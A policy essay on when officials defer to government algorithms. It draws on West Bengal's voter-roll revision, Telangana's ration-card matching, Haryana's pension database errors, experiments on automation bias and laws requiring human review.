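A better model cannot find people who are missing from its data. About 15 percent of people in Togo lived in households without a phone, so they had no call records to analyse. As Devpolicy points out, a salaried worker leaves records of wages and taxes, while a woman who sells food from home may leave almost none. A more capable model can extract more information from an agency's existing records. It may also help create new ones, such as by measuring building heights in satellite images that Senegal's administration has bought but not yet processed. But it cannot detect a sale that nobody wrote down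 or a brother's move out of the household. An agency's models could therefore become more accurate on average each year and still miss the same families.

People may also change their behaviour to suit the formula. Indonesia's later cash transfers ranked households partly by employment status, and formal employment fell by around 8 percent in the first year afterwards, probably because some people feared losing future payments if they took a registered job. The effect was modest and did not last. The Dakar formula is less vulnerable to this because owners cannot move their houses to cheaper neighbourhoods.

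### When deference is warranted

Knowing who is more accurate on average does not settle whether an official should defer, because an official who is usually worse than the algorithm may still know something that it lacks. Suppose both estimate the rent of a house and neither is systematically too high or too low. Let *a* be the typical size of the algorithm's error, *b* the typical size of the official's error, and *r* the correlation between the two. Giving the official's estimate some weight improves the result only if

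r < a / b

For example, if the algorithm is typically wrong by 30 and the official by 60, the official should defer completely once the correlation between their errors reaches 0.5, because he mostly repeats the algorithm's mistakes and adds his own. If their errors are unrelated, the best mixture gives his estimate a fifth of the weight and reduces the typical error from 30 to about 27, which may not justify his travel costs. An official who is as accurate as the algorithm and makes unrelated errors should not be ignored, because including his estimate would reduce the typical error to about 21.

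Researchers can test whether officials' estimates contain information the algorithm lacks by adding them to the algorithm and seeing whether its predictions improve. Knebelmann and colleagues did this in Dakar. The share of variation that the algorithm explained rose only from 86 to 87 percent, and the share of its predictions within 30 percent of the assessors' value rose from 58 to 63 percent. An official who defers to the algorithm therefore loses little accuracy for most houses in Dakar.

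Before an agency asks its officials to defer to an algorithm, it should test both against answers obtained independently of either. A few hundred randomly chosen cases would be enough to reveal a difference as large as the one in Dakar. Without such a sample, the agency is guessing at both *a* and *b*, and a vendor's claim about accuracy covers only *a*. The test should use the officials who would otherwise make the decisions, including any who are poorly informed or take bribes.

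The agency should also check errors separately for the people they would hurt most, because an average can hide those errors. In Dakar, that means counting the small houses the formula overvalues. A food department would count the entitled families who lose their cards, and it might reasonably treat one such loss as worse than several prosperous families keeping theirs.

Finally, the records have to cover the case, so it makes sense to decide on deference for a group of cases rather than a whole agency. The 2022 evidence suggests that Senegal's tax administration could use the score to choose which firms to audit among those with customs or treasury records, and let its inspectors choose among the rest, if it can get the inspectors to do the audits.

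Delhi's income check would probably work for a card with one name on it, if the tax record is current and belongs to the right person. It fails for the imagined family of six because the tax record does not show that the brother has moved out.

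## Does discretion disappear or move elsewhere?

Before an agency can use an algorithm, somebody has to decide which cases to leave to it, when two records count as a match, and what an official who disagrees may do. Bovens and Zouridis expected automation to move discretion from clerks to system designers, whereas its supporters hope it will remove discretion from public offices. The revision of the electoral roll in the Indian state of West Bengal in 2025 and 2026 fits Bovens and Zouridis's prediction better, although designers were not the only people who gained discretion. Some went to the national Election Commission, senior district officers and data-entry operators, and a great deal eventually went to judges, while a few decisions were left to nobody.

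### The revision in West Bengal

West Bengal had about 76.6 million registered voters when the revision began. The Election Commission of India, a constitutional body independent of the state government, asked voters to return a form and find themselves or a relative on the 2002 roll, the state's last roll to be revised as thoroughly. By law, each constituency's Electoral Registration Officer, a state civil servant, decides whether to delete a voter from the roll. The officer must hold an inquiry and give the voter a chance to be heard.

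Software compared the forms with a digitised copy of the 2002 roll and failed to link more than 3 million voters, whom officials called "unmapped". Midway through the exercise, the Commission switched on a second check, which looked for "logical discrepancies" among the voters it had linked. According to The Reporters' Collective (2026), a group of investigative journalists, this check flagged a voter if:

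- the name did not match the entry on the old roll;
- more than six voters had linked themselves to the same ancestor;
- a parent was less than 15 or more than 45 years older than the voter;
- a grandparent was less than 40 years older;
- the recorded gender did not fit the name.

SabrangIndia's *West Bengal* (2025) quotes the state's chief electoral officer, Manoj Kumar Agarwal, for the first count, and IANS's *West Bengal Voter List* (2026) relies on sources in his office for the second. Upadhaya's *In West Bengal, Errors, Opacity & A Skew Against Muslim Voters* (2026) reports on the roll that the Commission published in February. The Indian Express's *Until mid-May, barely 6,000 appeals cleared by Bengal SIR tribunals* uses official data for the later figures.

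| Date | Voters | Millions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Flagged for logical discrepancies | 13.6 | SabrangIndia |
| 3 January 2026 | Still flagged after scrutiny | 9.15 | IANS |
| 28 February | Awaiting adjudication when the "final" roll came out | 6.01 | Upadhaya |
| By mid-April | Deleted after adjudication | 2.72 | The Indian Express |
| Before polling on 23 and 29 April | Restored in time to vote | 0.0016 | The Indian Express |

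The revision removed 9.1 million names in all, according to Hindustan Times' *Election Commission acted within powers in SIR exercise, Supreme Court says*. Officials had removed most of the others in December, on the grounds that people whose forms had not come back had died, moved away or registered twice.

The fall from 13.6 million to 9.15 million is the least certain step. IANS attributed it to a thorough evaluation of the first list, and a later IANS report, published in The Siasat Daily as *West Bengal SIR*, gave a similar figure of about 9.4 million. But on 19 January, the Supreme Court of India recorded in *Mostari Banu versus The Election Commission of India & Ors* (2026) that about 14 million people had received notices, and it still put the logical-discrepancy group at 13.6 million. Either the court was using the December figure, or many people whom the Commission had supposedly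 cleared received notices anyway.

### Choosing what counts as suspicious

Whoever set these limits exercised discretion over every voter in the state, but the Commission has not said who that was. Sources also disagree on what the limits were. The Collective gives 45 years as the largest acceptable age gap between a voter and a parent, while the Supreme Court and IANS give 50. Accounts also differ on whether the check flagged families with six voters linked to one person or only those with seven. For a family of six, the difference would decide whether all of them had to attend a hearing. Large families accounted for 2.4 million of the cases in IANS's breakdown.

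At least one limit looks like a mistake. If a man and his son each became fathers at 19, the man is 38 years older than his grandchild. Both 19-year gaps pass the test for parents, but the 38-year gap fails the test for grandparents. IANS put the number of voters flagged under the grandparent test at 300,000.

The rule on names accounted for the most cases, 5.1 million. Software turned the old roll, mostly in Bengali script, into machine-readable text, spelled the names in English letters and compared them with the names on the new forms. Each step could introduce a difference. In a separate investigation of the hearing notices, The Reporters' Collective found that the software spelled Xalxo, a surname common in the Oraon tribal community, as Khalkho, and then reported a mismatch. Rejanul Karim Tarafdar, who had helped oversee elections for nearly a decade, told Upadhaya that his entry now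 contained his father's name and a misspelling of the Bengali word for "father".

It is hard to call this anyone's discretion. An officer who summons a man because his surname looks odd has made a choice, but probably nobody chose to treat Xalxo and Khalkho as different names. Somebody did choose to compare names in English spelling without detailed tests of the digitised rolls, and the summonses followed from that. The Commission had reason to expect errors, because it had told the Supreme Court that many of the suspected duplicates that software found in the state of Bihar were not duplicates, as The Reporters' Collective noted in an earlier report.

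The rules also affected some communities more than others. Many Muslims shorten Mohammed to Md and Sheikh to Sk, and the software treated the short forms as different names. Murshidabad and Malda, two districts with Muslim majorities, had very few unmapped voters, but in March they had 1.1 million and 0.83 million people awaiting adjudication. These figures don't show that anyone intended the unequal effect.

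The flags did not oblige the Commission to act. The same kind of check flagged 23.5 million people in Madhya Pradesh, 41 percent of the state's voters. Yet LiveLaw (2026) reports that Justice Joymalya Bagchi of the Supreme Court remarked in April that the Commission had departed from its process in other states by introducing the category in West Bengal. The Commission may have run the check in several states but seriously pursued the results in only one, which would be a very large use of discretion. The Collective's reports differ on how far other states went.

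### Who issued the notices?

An Electoral Registration Officer who doubts that someone is eligible to vote may issue a notice. In December 2025, an officer in Nadia district told The Indian Express, in an interview that SabrangIndia reproduced, that he could generate notices for unmapped voters by pressing a button. But in cases of logical discrepancies, he said, "we have no power to decide which elector will be called for a hearing".

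An association of West Bengal civil servants complained to Agarwal that month. Its general secretary, Saikat Asraf Ali, wrote that people would "only blame the ERO" for deletions that the Commission had made without the officer's knowledge. The passages SabrangIndia quotes from the letter concern names missing from the draft roll, but SabrangIndia reports the complaint as also covering notices that the officers had no part in generating. An official in Agarwal's office asked why the officers were raising this now, when they had received detailed instructions in October. The same official conceded much of the complaint by saying that the Commission would decide how to generate the notices for logical discrepancies.

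The Commission gave a different account to the Supreme Court. It said there was "no automated generation of notices" and that officers signed them "after application of mind", using their own information and information sent by booth-level officers, the local staff who deal with voters.

The Collective calls this misleading. Officers in Kolkata and Nadia described signing 4,000 to 5,000 printed notices a day with the help of a few deputies. At 4,000 notices in an eight-hour day, one person would have about seven seconds for each, and four people sharing the work would have about half a minute. A senior official in the state election office told the Collective that whether this amounted to full, partial or no application of mind was "a question of degree".

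The software chose the names and the officers signed the notices, so a lawyer can say the officers issued them. The factual dispute is over whether officers removed names from the list before signing. On 27 December, Agarwal's office gave them permission to remove some, telling them not to serve automatically generated notices on voters left unmapped by faulty digitisation. Unnamed senior officials told the press that booth-level officers were also settling minor logical discrepancies themselves. The officers the Collective interviewed said they were not, because there were too many cases and they feared getting one wrong.

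The Collective's evidence on this comes from five constituency-level officials, a source in the state office and more than a dozen booth-level officials, most of them anonymous. That is a small sample for such a large state. But the Commission did not answer the Collective's questions, and it could settle the matter by publishing how many notices each officer withdrew.

### Who could approve a voter?

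In late January, the Collective's reporters watched an officer in a district on the Bangladeshi border open ERONET, the Commission's software for managing the roll. His button for approving voters had disappeared. That morning he had still been able to clear some name mismatches himself, but now he could only delete the voter or forward the case to the District Election Officer, the district's most senior administrator.

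On 23 January the Commission assigned 25 micro-observers to each district to support a special roll observer, and the software then also required the micro-observers and the roll observer to clear every suspect voter. Under the Commission's original order, observers would have checked a sample of 250 forms. The reporters found no written order that set out the new duties or explained what a voter had to prove. On the screen they saw, an officer could apparently delete a voter with one click but needed several other people's agreement to keep one on the roll.

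Some discretion also moved down the hierarchy. A District Election Officer cannot read thousands of files, so one such office gave log-ins to data-entry operators. One of them, a recent engineering graduate whom the Collective calls Adrija, reviewed 300 to 350 cases a day. She had no written checklist, so she and her colleagues wrote standard findings, which she pasted into the software. When an office replied that it had probably issued a document but that a fire had destroyed its registers, she did not know how to handle a decision that the law had given to a registration officer.

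The registration officers also kept some discretion, mostly by working around the software, which accepted only the 12 kinds of document on the Commission's list. For logical discrepancies, one officer also accepted ration cards, death certificates and income-tax identity cards, and some of these went into the system under the wrong category. Another relied on tax cards but kept the copies in a paper file. At least three district administrators asked the state election office for written instructions, got no answer, and carried on with their own methods.

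Officials who enter data always have some influence over the output, as the badly recorded houses in Dakar showed, but these officers used it deliberately. They probably spared some voters a lot of trouble, but they also left a database whose labels auditors cannot trust.

The Collective learned from the annual disclosures of Tata Consultancy Services, a large Indian software company, that the company had operated ERONET since 2023. The Collective did not establish whether the company's staff chose any of the limits or only programmed what the Commission asked for.

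### The Commission's reasons

The Commission had a plausible reason to take decisions away from local officials. According to The Siasat Daily, officials in Agarwal's office said that people had kept fake entries on the roll by linking them to real voters. In some cases, eight to ten people claimed to be children of the same elderly voter, who turned out at the hearing to have only two. In another, a 64-year-old man appeared to have sons aged 60 and 59, both of whom were fake.

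A booth-level officer who protects such entries, for money or for a party, will not report them, but a central check does not depend on him. The argument for automating ration cards is the same. Even a commentary in The Wire that is hostile to the revision describes the software as a way to bypass local officials whom the authorities did not trust.

However, the officials gave examples but no count. A check that flags 13.6 million people will find some fraud even if its rules are poor, so a few striking cases are weak evidence of how many of the others it flagged were fake.

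### Judges take over

According to Supreme Today, the Supreme Court of India had confirmed in an earlier order that registration officers and their assistants held final authority. On 20 February 2026, the Court took the pending cases away from them. It described a "blame game" and a "trust deficit" between the Commission and the state government, which supplied the officers. The two sides could not agree on whether the officers were senior enough, and the judges thought it nearly impossible to find out. They asked the High Court in Calcutta to provide serving and retired judges instead, assisted by the Commission's micro-observers and state officials.

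About 700 judicial officers took part, including 200 from two other states, according to Verdictum (2026). They had 6.01 million cases, or nearly 8,600 each. SCC Online (2026) quotes the Supreme Court as noting on 13 April that they had completed this "herculean task". If they had worked every day from 20 February until then, each would have decided about 165 cases a day.

The judges deleted 45 percent of the voters whose cases they decided. Roy (2026), in *Can't Interfere with Poll Results unless Winning Margin Less Than Number of Exclusions*, reports that the Commission cited a rejection rate of 47 percent in court. The rejection rate is the best evidence that the Commission's flags had merit. But the judges saw only the cases that remained after earlier scrutiny, and they could hardly have investigated most of them at the speed they worked.

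Deleted voters could appeal to 19 tribunals of retired judges. On 13 April the Supreme Court refused to let people vote while their appeals were pending. A few days later, as Supreme Court Observer's *West Bengal SIR* explains, it let people vote if they won their appeals by 21 or 27 April, depending on the phase of polling. Only 1,607 people got back on the roll in time.

Appellants have won most of the cases decided since then. According to an official reply to a Congress politician, cited in National Herald's *Bengal* (2026), about 82,000 appeals had been decided by 7 August and 75,339 names restored. *Supreme Court Hints Steps To Fast-Track Pending WB SIR Appeals* (Saxena, 2026) reports that lawyers told the Supreme Court in October that about 93 percent of 126,194 decided appeals had succeeded, but it also gives a lower count of 102,000.

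The tribunals had decided only about 3 percent of the 3.8 million appeals, and they may have begun with the easiest. Hindustan Times' *WB SIR* reports that they work from documents and expect to call only doubtful cases for a hearing. The results so far therefore don't show that 93 percent of the deletions were wrong. Still, by the tribunals' own decisions, at least 75,000 people entitled to be on the roll had been removed from it.

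The Supreme Court had meanwhile upheld the revision as a whole on 27 May. The Tribune's *Supreme Court upholds validity of SIR of electoral rolls* quotes the Chief Justice on the law that lets the Commission order a special revision "in such manner as the Election Commission may deem fit". The judges would not strike the revision down merely because it differed from a routine one. The ruling gives the Commission's system-level discretion a firm legal basis, but the registration officer is still legally responsible for each deletion.

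On 23 November the court told the Commission to add more tribunals and told the tribunals to hear deleted voters first (Saxena, *West Bengal SIR*, 2026). This could make a large difference, because National Herald reports that 3.1 million of the appeals challenge voters whom the judges kept on the roll. That number may be too high. The Free Press Journal's *West Bengal SIR* (2026) quotes a lawyer who said that about 2.2 million appeals were pending and asked the court to let the people concerned vote, which suggests that many more of the appeals came from deleted voters.

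### When a coded rule softens

Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, calls coded discretion asymmetric because a front-line official can soften a rule in one case, but a coded rule softens only when somebody changes the system. For example, a booth-level officer who knows a family called Xalxo can see that it is the family on the old roll. He can drop the summons if he has the power to do so, but he cannot help a Xalxo in the next constituency.

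The officers in West Bengal who filed ration cards under the wrong category are a partial exception. They softened a coded rule for individual voters, but they had to falsify the record to do it.

Changing the system can also help far more people than any officer could. If IANS's figures are right, 4.4 million people came off the suspect list within a few weeks. The Collective reports that in at least one state the Commission kept adjusting the software during the revision, which reduced the number of suspicious cases, although it published no explanation of how it had resolved the cases in West Bengal. A coded rule can become stricter just as quickly. When the Commission removed a button, the officers who had relied on it immediately lost the power it gave them.

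The people who can change the rule have usually not met the people it affects. A booth-level officer knows that Xalxo and Khalkho are the same name, but he has to tell whoever maintains the software through a hierarchy in which even district administrators could not get an answer about documents. This is a stronger objection to coded rules than their rigidity, because a rule that is easy to change in theory can last for years if nobody who can change it hears about its mistakes.

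In 2013, according to Dedyaev, a single administrative decision let a Michigan system called MiDAS accuse people of unemployment fraud automatically, and it falsely accused about 40,000. Undoing this took lawsuits, new legislation and a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in 2024.

### Canada and two American counties

How much the asymmetry matters depends on what the software is allowed to do. Canada's immigration department uses software to sort temporary visa applications from people abroad. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the department's impact assessment of this system and an outside peer review. The software can find an applicant eligible, but only an officer can refuse one. An officer also screens every applicant for admissibility and can reconsider eligibility if new information turns up.

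In Canada, an applicant with unusual papers still gets a human judgment, though possibly a slow one. In West Bengal, the software raised the doubt and an officer needed permission to settle it in the voter's favour. An overly strict coded rule does less harm in the Canadian arrangement, because the cases it fails to approve go to someone who has discretion.

Canadian officers do not see the rules used to sort applications or the software's analysis of those applications. The department can argue that this keeps their judgment independent. It also makes it hard for officers to notice when a rule is wrong, so what they learn from applicants may never reach the people who could fix the rule.

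Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help. Dedyaev thinks the county avoided drifting towards punishment largely because the burden of the model's mistakes falls on the county, which at worst helps somebody who would have managed alone. This is too generous if the county cannot help everyone, because each unnecessary offer then takes a place from someone who needed it, much as a wrongly kept ration card does in Delhi.

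In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a model informs decisions about child welfare, and published data show how often staff depart from its recommendations. An official can soften the result for one family, but the system as a whole has been much harder to change. Dedyaev tracked six of its features, including how people can appeal and who bears the consequences of errors, and found that none changed in nine years of outside evaluations, press investigation and federal scrutiny. Giving officials an override therefore addresses only part of the problem, because it lets them change individual decisions but not the system that produces them.

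But coded systems aren't always hard to change. Washington State's legislature used ordinary laws in 2018 and 2022 to strengthen the supportive purpose of a system for young people leaving foster care. Dedyaev's study covers only six systems, and he did all the coding himself, so it is better evidence that these patterns exist than of how common they are.

### Can outsiders inspect the discretion that has moved?

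She would first have to get the rules, though. In West Bengal the rules came out through journalists and court papers, in versions that disagree. The Commission gave many instructions through WhatsApp groups and video conferences, or by changing the software. The Collective has published the written orders it obtained, up to 23 January, but they contain no checklist for the observers who had to approve each voter.

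Outsiders can find patterns in whom a rule flags even when the rule is secret, provided they can see the flagged names. The Sabar Institute, a research group in Kolkata, examined five polling booths in the Bhabanipur constituency. In one of them, Muslims made up 11 percent of the voters whom officials had marked as absent, moved or dead, but 72 percent of those whom the software flagged for logical discrepancies. Such a pattern would be much harder to detect in separate decisions by many officers with different habits. On 19 January the Supreme Court ordered officials to display the names of flagged voters in village council and local government offices, which makes this kind of check easier.

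Canada discloses much more. Its impact assessment has 65 questions about risks and 41 about reducing them. The department also chose a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, and kept it when reviewers recommended experimenting with more complex models, because a tree is easier to explain. Yet only nine of the risk questions call for a long written answer, and Das and colleagues found little detail about which facts the software uses or how it separates simple applications from complex ones. These choices correspond to the age limits in West Bengal, so an agency can complete a long assessment and still leave most of its system-level discretion undisclosed.

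A change log would reveal more. It would list each limit in the software, the date of every change, the official who approved it, and the number of people it affected. West Bengal's might fill two or three pages. It could show whether the largest permitted age gap was 45 years or 50, why 4.4 million people came off the suspect list around New Year, and who removed the approval button.

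## Do officials defer, and does human review catch errors?

Food officials in Telangana could overrule their software, unlike election officers in West Bengal, who lost the button that let them approve a voter. Before deciding on a ration card, the food officials had to check whether Samagra Vedika, the state's record-matching system, approved the family. According to the Pulitzer Center, they could then follow its output or give reasons and evidence for going against it. Formally, this met the demand that a human make the final decision.

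### How a rickshaw puller came to own a car

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old widow, peels garlic for a living in Hyderabad and shares a three-room house with 12 relatives. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw until he fell ill with cancer. Samagra Vedika recorded him as the owner of a car, and Telangana doesn't give ration cards to families with a four-wheeled vehicle.

The car belonged to a man called Syed Hyder Ali. Amnesty International has described how such software links records. The state had more than 380 million records, which would make about 72 quadrillion pairs, so the software first cleans the data and groups similar records. Within each group, it compares pairs on details such as name, address, date of birth, phone number and father's name. It scores how likely each pair is to concern the same person, and counts any pair above a cut-off as a match. It then combines matched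 records into one profile, so a wrong match puts the car in the same profile as the ration card.

Suppose the cut-off for a match is 80 out of 100. Two men in the same city who share most of their names might score 83, especially if one file has no date of birth. A cut-off of 90 would keep the men separate, but it would also miss some real car owners whose middle name appears on only some of their documents. Amnesty could not find out what cut-off Telangana uses.

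The state had cancelled the family's card in 2016, the year it began testing Samagra Vedika in the food scheme. Officials held Bee's renewal application for four years, then rejected it in 2021 because of the car. It is unclear whether the car was also the reason for the original cancellation. Bee told the reporters that nobody had visited the house.

With help from a local non-profit group, she obtained the registration number and found the car's real owner. The officials agreed that the algorithm was wrong but still refused the card, now saying that the family earned too much. The Pulitzer Center reports that this was untrue. In January 2024 she was still waiting.

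The officials deferred to the algorithm when they rejected the application without a visit. But automation bias cannot explain why they refused the card after admitting the mistake, because by then they no longer believed the output. More training in spotting false matches would not have helped the applicant at that stage.

Officials in several departments told The Reporters' Collective that they go by the algorithm because "people lie and hide their wealth". An official who believes this will not learn much from a crowded house or a widow's account of her income, since a family hiding its wealth could present the same evidence. The reporter thought following the algorithm also "helps pass the blame" when an eligible family goes without benefits. An agency could correct a mistaken belief about claimants by showing its staff how often the flags are wrong, but if officials fear blame, it has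 to change what happens to those who disagree with the software.

### How many of Telangana's cancellations were wrong?

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications. Samagra Vedika cannot have caused all of these decisions, because the state did not use it for food before 2016. The government first claimed that everyone it had removed was fraudulent and that removing them had saved a lot of money.

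In April 2022, the Supreme Court of India heard a case that the activist SQ Masood had brought for the excluded families. According to The News Minute, his lawyer said the state had cancelled cards based on a computer algorithm without giving people a chance to be heard. The judges said the state should have been more cautious and ordered it to send staff to verify all roughly 1.9 million cancelled cards.

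The published results cover only families who applied for verification. By July 2022 the state had received 491,899 applications, about one for every four cancelled cards. It had processed 205,734 and approved 15,471 of those, or 7.5 percent. If officials approved the same share of the remaining applications, about 37,000 families in total would get their cards back.

Pulitzer Center concluded that the state had wrongly rejected at least 7.5 percent of the cards, but the true share could be lower. A family might have become poor after 2016, in which case the state could restore its card without having been wrong to cancel it, and families with a good case were probably more likely to apply. The share could also be higher, because some entitled families may never have heard about the verification, and an official who relied on the same databases would have repeated the original mistake. The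 figure is best understood as a count of the more than 15,000 families who got their cards back after a second check.

The state had said that its software attached a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5 percent of cases, and that it had corrected most of these errors. This doesn't strictly contradict the 7.5 percent figure, which is for cards rather than matches. But even a 5 percent error rate would affect many families when a state cancels millions of cards.

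### Living pensioners recorded as dead

Officials in the northern state of Haryana had even clearer evidence. The state's family database, Parivar Pehchan Patra, gives each family an identity number and links its members to birth and death registers, tax returns, land records and other files. Haryana began using it in 2020 to decide who qualifies for welfare.

Pulitzer Center's *In India, an Algorithm Declares Them Dead* (2024) reports that Dhuli Chand, aged 102, lost his pension of ₹2,750 a month because the database listed him as dead. His grandson said the family went to the district offices at least ten times, five of them with Chand. Nothing changed until September 2022, when Chand dressed as a bridegroom and rode through the town of Rohtak in a wedding procession with a placard stating that he was alive. After he met a local politician, officials admitted the mistake and released his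 pension.

Nobody who met Chand can have believed the record, but the experience of another couple, Ram Chander and Ompati, suggests that the officials he met may have lacked the power to correct it. The family database changed the couple's status to "alive" in July 2022, but a second government database still listed them as dead. A local data-entry operator then submitted a request to mark them as alive, which was approved only after they went in person to the office of a senior district official. The operator could see that they were alive but apparently had no power to change the record. Even if this counts as deferring to the algorithm, better judgment by the operator might not have prevented it.

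Correcting a record could also require a document that depended on the same record. The database recorded incomes of ₹600,000 each for a widow called Daya Kor and her nine-year-old granddaughter. Officials told her son to get an income certificate, but the issuing office asked him for the family's entry in the database.

In August 2023, Haryana's chief minister told the state assembly that the government had stopped 63,353 old-age pensions because of the database, and had later found 44,050 of these people eligible. That is 70 percent, roughly ten times the rate Telangana admitted. The two rates come from different kinds of check, so they can't be used to compare the accuracy of the two states' software.

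The figure also supports human review. After Chand's procession, thousands of people complained at the welfare offices, and the government set up camps across the state to review the data. People had already been bringing the same kind of evidence to officials' counters every day, and officials could recognise errors once the government had told them to look for them and made it possible to correct them.

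The camps did not end the problem. According to The Tribune's *Pension predicament*, a 73-year-old man whose wife had died discovered in July 2025 that the database listed him as dead too. Another man in the same district, who has a wife and two children, learned that the state had approved him for a pension reserved for unmarried people. Officials wanted a marriage certificate before they would correct the record.

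People may not know there is a mistake to report. In the neighbouring state of Rajasthan, payments to Sangri Devi, an elderly woman with a visual impairment, stopped in 2022 because the government had recorded her as dead. Her son told Pulitzer Center much later that the family had only just found out why.

### What experiments find

News reports are a poor guide to how often officials defer to algorithms, because journalists rarely report on an official who noticed a false match and fixed it. Experiments can compare what people do with and without an algorithm's advice.

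Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants judged teachers after receiving a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert, as would be expected if they trusted machines more.

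The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority, and it made little difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The researchers call this tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype "selective adherence".

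The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud. The researchers suggested that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination, which is plausible, but the experiment could not test this explanation.

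These results show that participants deferred to algorithms no more than to experts, but not whether they relied too much on both. The participants also had no backlog and no superior, and no experiment on paper would reproduce the time it takes an official to disagree with an algorithm. A clerk in Hyderabad who accepts a flag because disagreeing takes an afternoon would look just like one with automation bias.

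Selective adherence may be the more useful idea for Telangana. Officials who think that claimants hide their wealth will readily believe a record of a hidden car. They might be much more sceptical if the software classified a family they suspected of hiding wealth as poor. An agency could test this by comparing how often its officials reject the software's approvals with how often they reject its refusals.

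*‘Just like I thought’* reports a related result among Dutch police officers who used a mock crime-prediction system. They followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations did not affect their trust. Such officers can correct a bad recommendation that looks wrong to them, but they are unlikely to catch one that repeats their own mistake, which is when a second opinion would be most useful.

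### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

Many governments have nevertheless made human review their main protection. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty, including the European Union's data protection law and laws in Kenya and South Africa, restrict decisions that a computer makes on its own. Fourteen stress that officials must have discretion to depart from an algorithm's output. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely.

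Green thinks none of these will reliably work. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone press a button. Giving officials real discretion does not help if people are bad at telling which outputs are wrong, and according to most of the research he reviewed, they are. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged the computer's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often reject the recommendations of risk scores, but mostly to detain people recommended for release, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

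Some of the laws let a person ask for human review afterwards. Green objects that this leaves the work to people who have already been harmed, many of whom lack the means or knowledge to ask. His objection fits what happened in Telangana, where applications for verification covered only about a quarter of the cancelled cards, even after an order from the country's highest court.

Green's pessimism applies less well to the quality of the review itself. A judge who overrides a risk score is replacing one prediction with another. An official who overrides a false match is correcting a fact that somebody can check today, such as who owns a car or whether a man is alive. People who are bad at improving on predictions may still be good at recognising that a 102-year-old in front of them is alive. Even in child welfare, where staff do have to predict, an evaluation in Allegheny County that Green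 cites found that they were able to override many of the algorithm's errors.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and get public approval. To get such evidence for Samagra Vedika, the state could have mixed a few hundred known false matches in with the real flags and counted how many officials corrected. This would have cost little compared with re-verifying 1.9 million cards.

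### Language models and the well-written mistake

When a system wrongly flags a family as owning a car, an official has one fact to check, but a language model can put the same error in the middle of a page of reasoning. Some of the most relevant evidence on how professionals in a poorer country handle such errors comes from doctors in Pakistan.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial of whether wrong AI advice worsens doctors' diagnoses. According to NEJM Clinician's summary, *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group got advice without errors, while the researchers inserted serious clinical errors into the other group's advice. About 70 percent of the participants consulted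 ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed advice scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

The doctors had learned about AI, knew the subject and were free to ignore the advice, yet it still misled them. Welfare officials would probably be misled too, since they usually have less training in AI and in their own field. A short course on the weaknesses of language models is therefore unlikely to protect a family from a false statement in a summary of its file.

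Other parts of the trial apply less well to officials. A doctor has to reason from symptoms to a diagnosis, while an official who doubts a summary can check the file if he has time, though a busy department might allow only five minutes per case. The doctors were treating imaginary patients and risked no reprimand. The researchers also put the errors in deliberately, so the trial doesn't measure how often a model makes them. It used ChatGPT running GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with much stronger models. These may make fewer mistakes, but people may also check them less.

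*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that such advice can improve decisions while also misleading people. An agency that measured only its average accuracy would see the improvement but could miss the new mistakes.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians of a nudge meant to make doctors check an LLM's advice more closely when it is less accurate. A food department could copy such a prompt cheaply. But it would target inattention, and the officials who refused Bee a card had already looked closely enough to agree that the car was not hers.

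### When overriding pays

Even an attentive official may follow an output he doubts if he expects more trouble from disagreeing. Suppose he cares only about blame. If he overrides a flag and the family turns out to own the car, he gets 10 units of blame for letting a cheat through. If he accepts a flag and the family turns out to be poor, he gets 1 unit, because he followed the system. Let *p* be his confidence that the flag is wrong. Overriding then costs him 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, and accepting costs him 1 × *p*, so he overrides only if

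p > 10 / (10 + 1)

or about 91 percent. In general, the threshold is the blame for a wrong override divided by the sum of the two kinds of blame. The numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare reforms.

| What the agency changes | Blame for a wrong override | Blame for a wrong acceptance | How sure the official must be that the flag is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 1 | 91% |
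| Logs overrides but not acceptances | 20 | 1 | 95% |
| Protects officials who override in good faith | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Rechecks a sample of accepted flags and traces the wrong ones | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Adds both the protection and the rechecks | 3 | 5 | 38% |

Logging can therefore make matters worse if the agency records only the cases in which an official disagreed with the software. A mistaken override is then recorded under the official's name, while a mistaken acceptance looks like the software's fault. The agency can find out which acceptances were wrong only if it logs them too and someone visits some of the families involved.

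In Haryana, 70 percent of the pensions that the state stopped because of the family database belonged to eligible people. An official who knew only this about a case would accept the database's flag under the original incentives, even though the flag was probably wrong. The rechecks would change his decision, but legal protection alone would not, because he would still need to be 75 percent sure that the flag was wrong.

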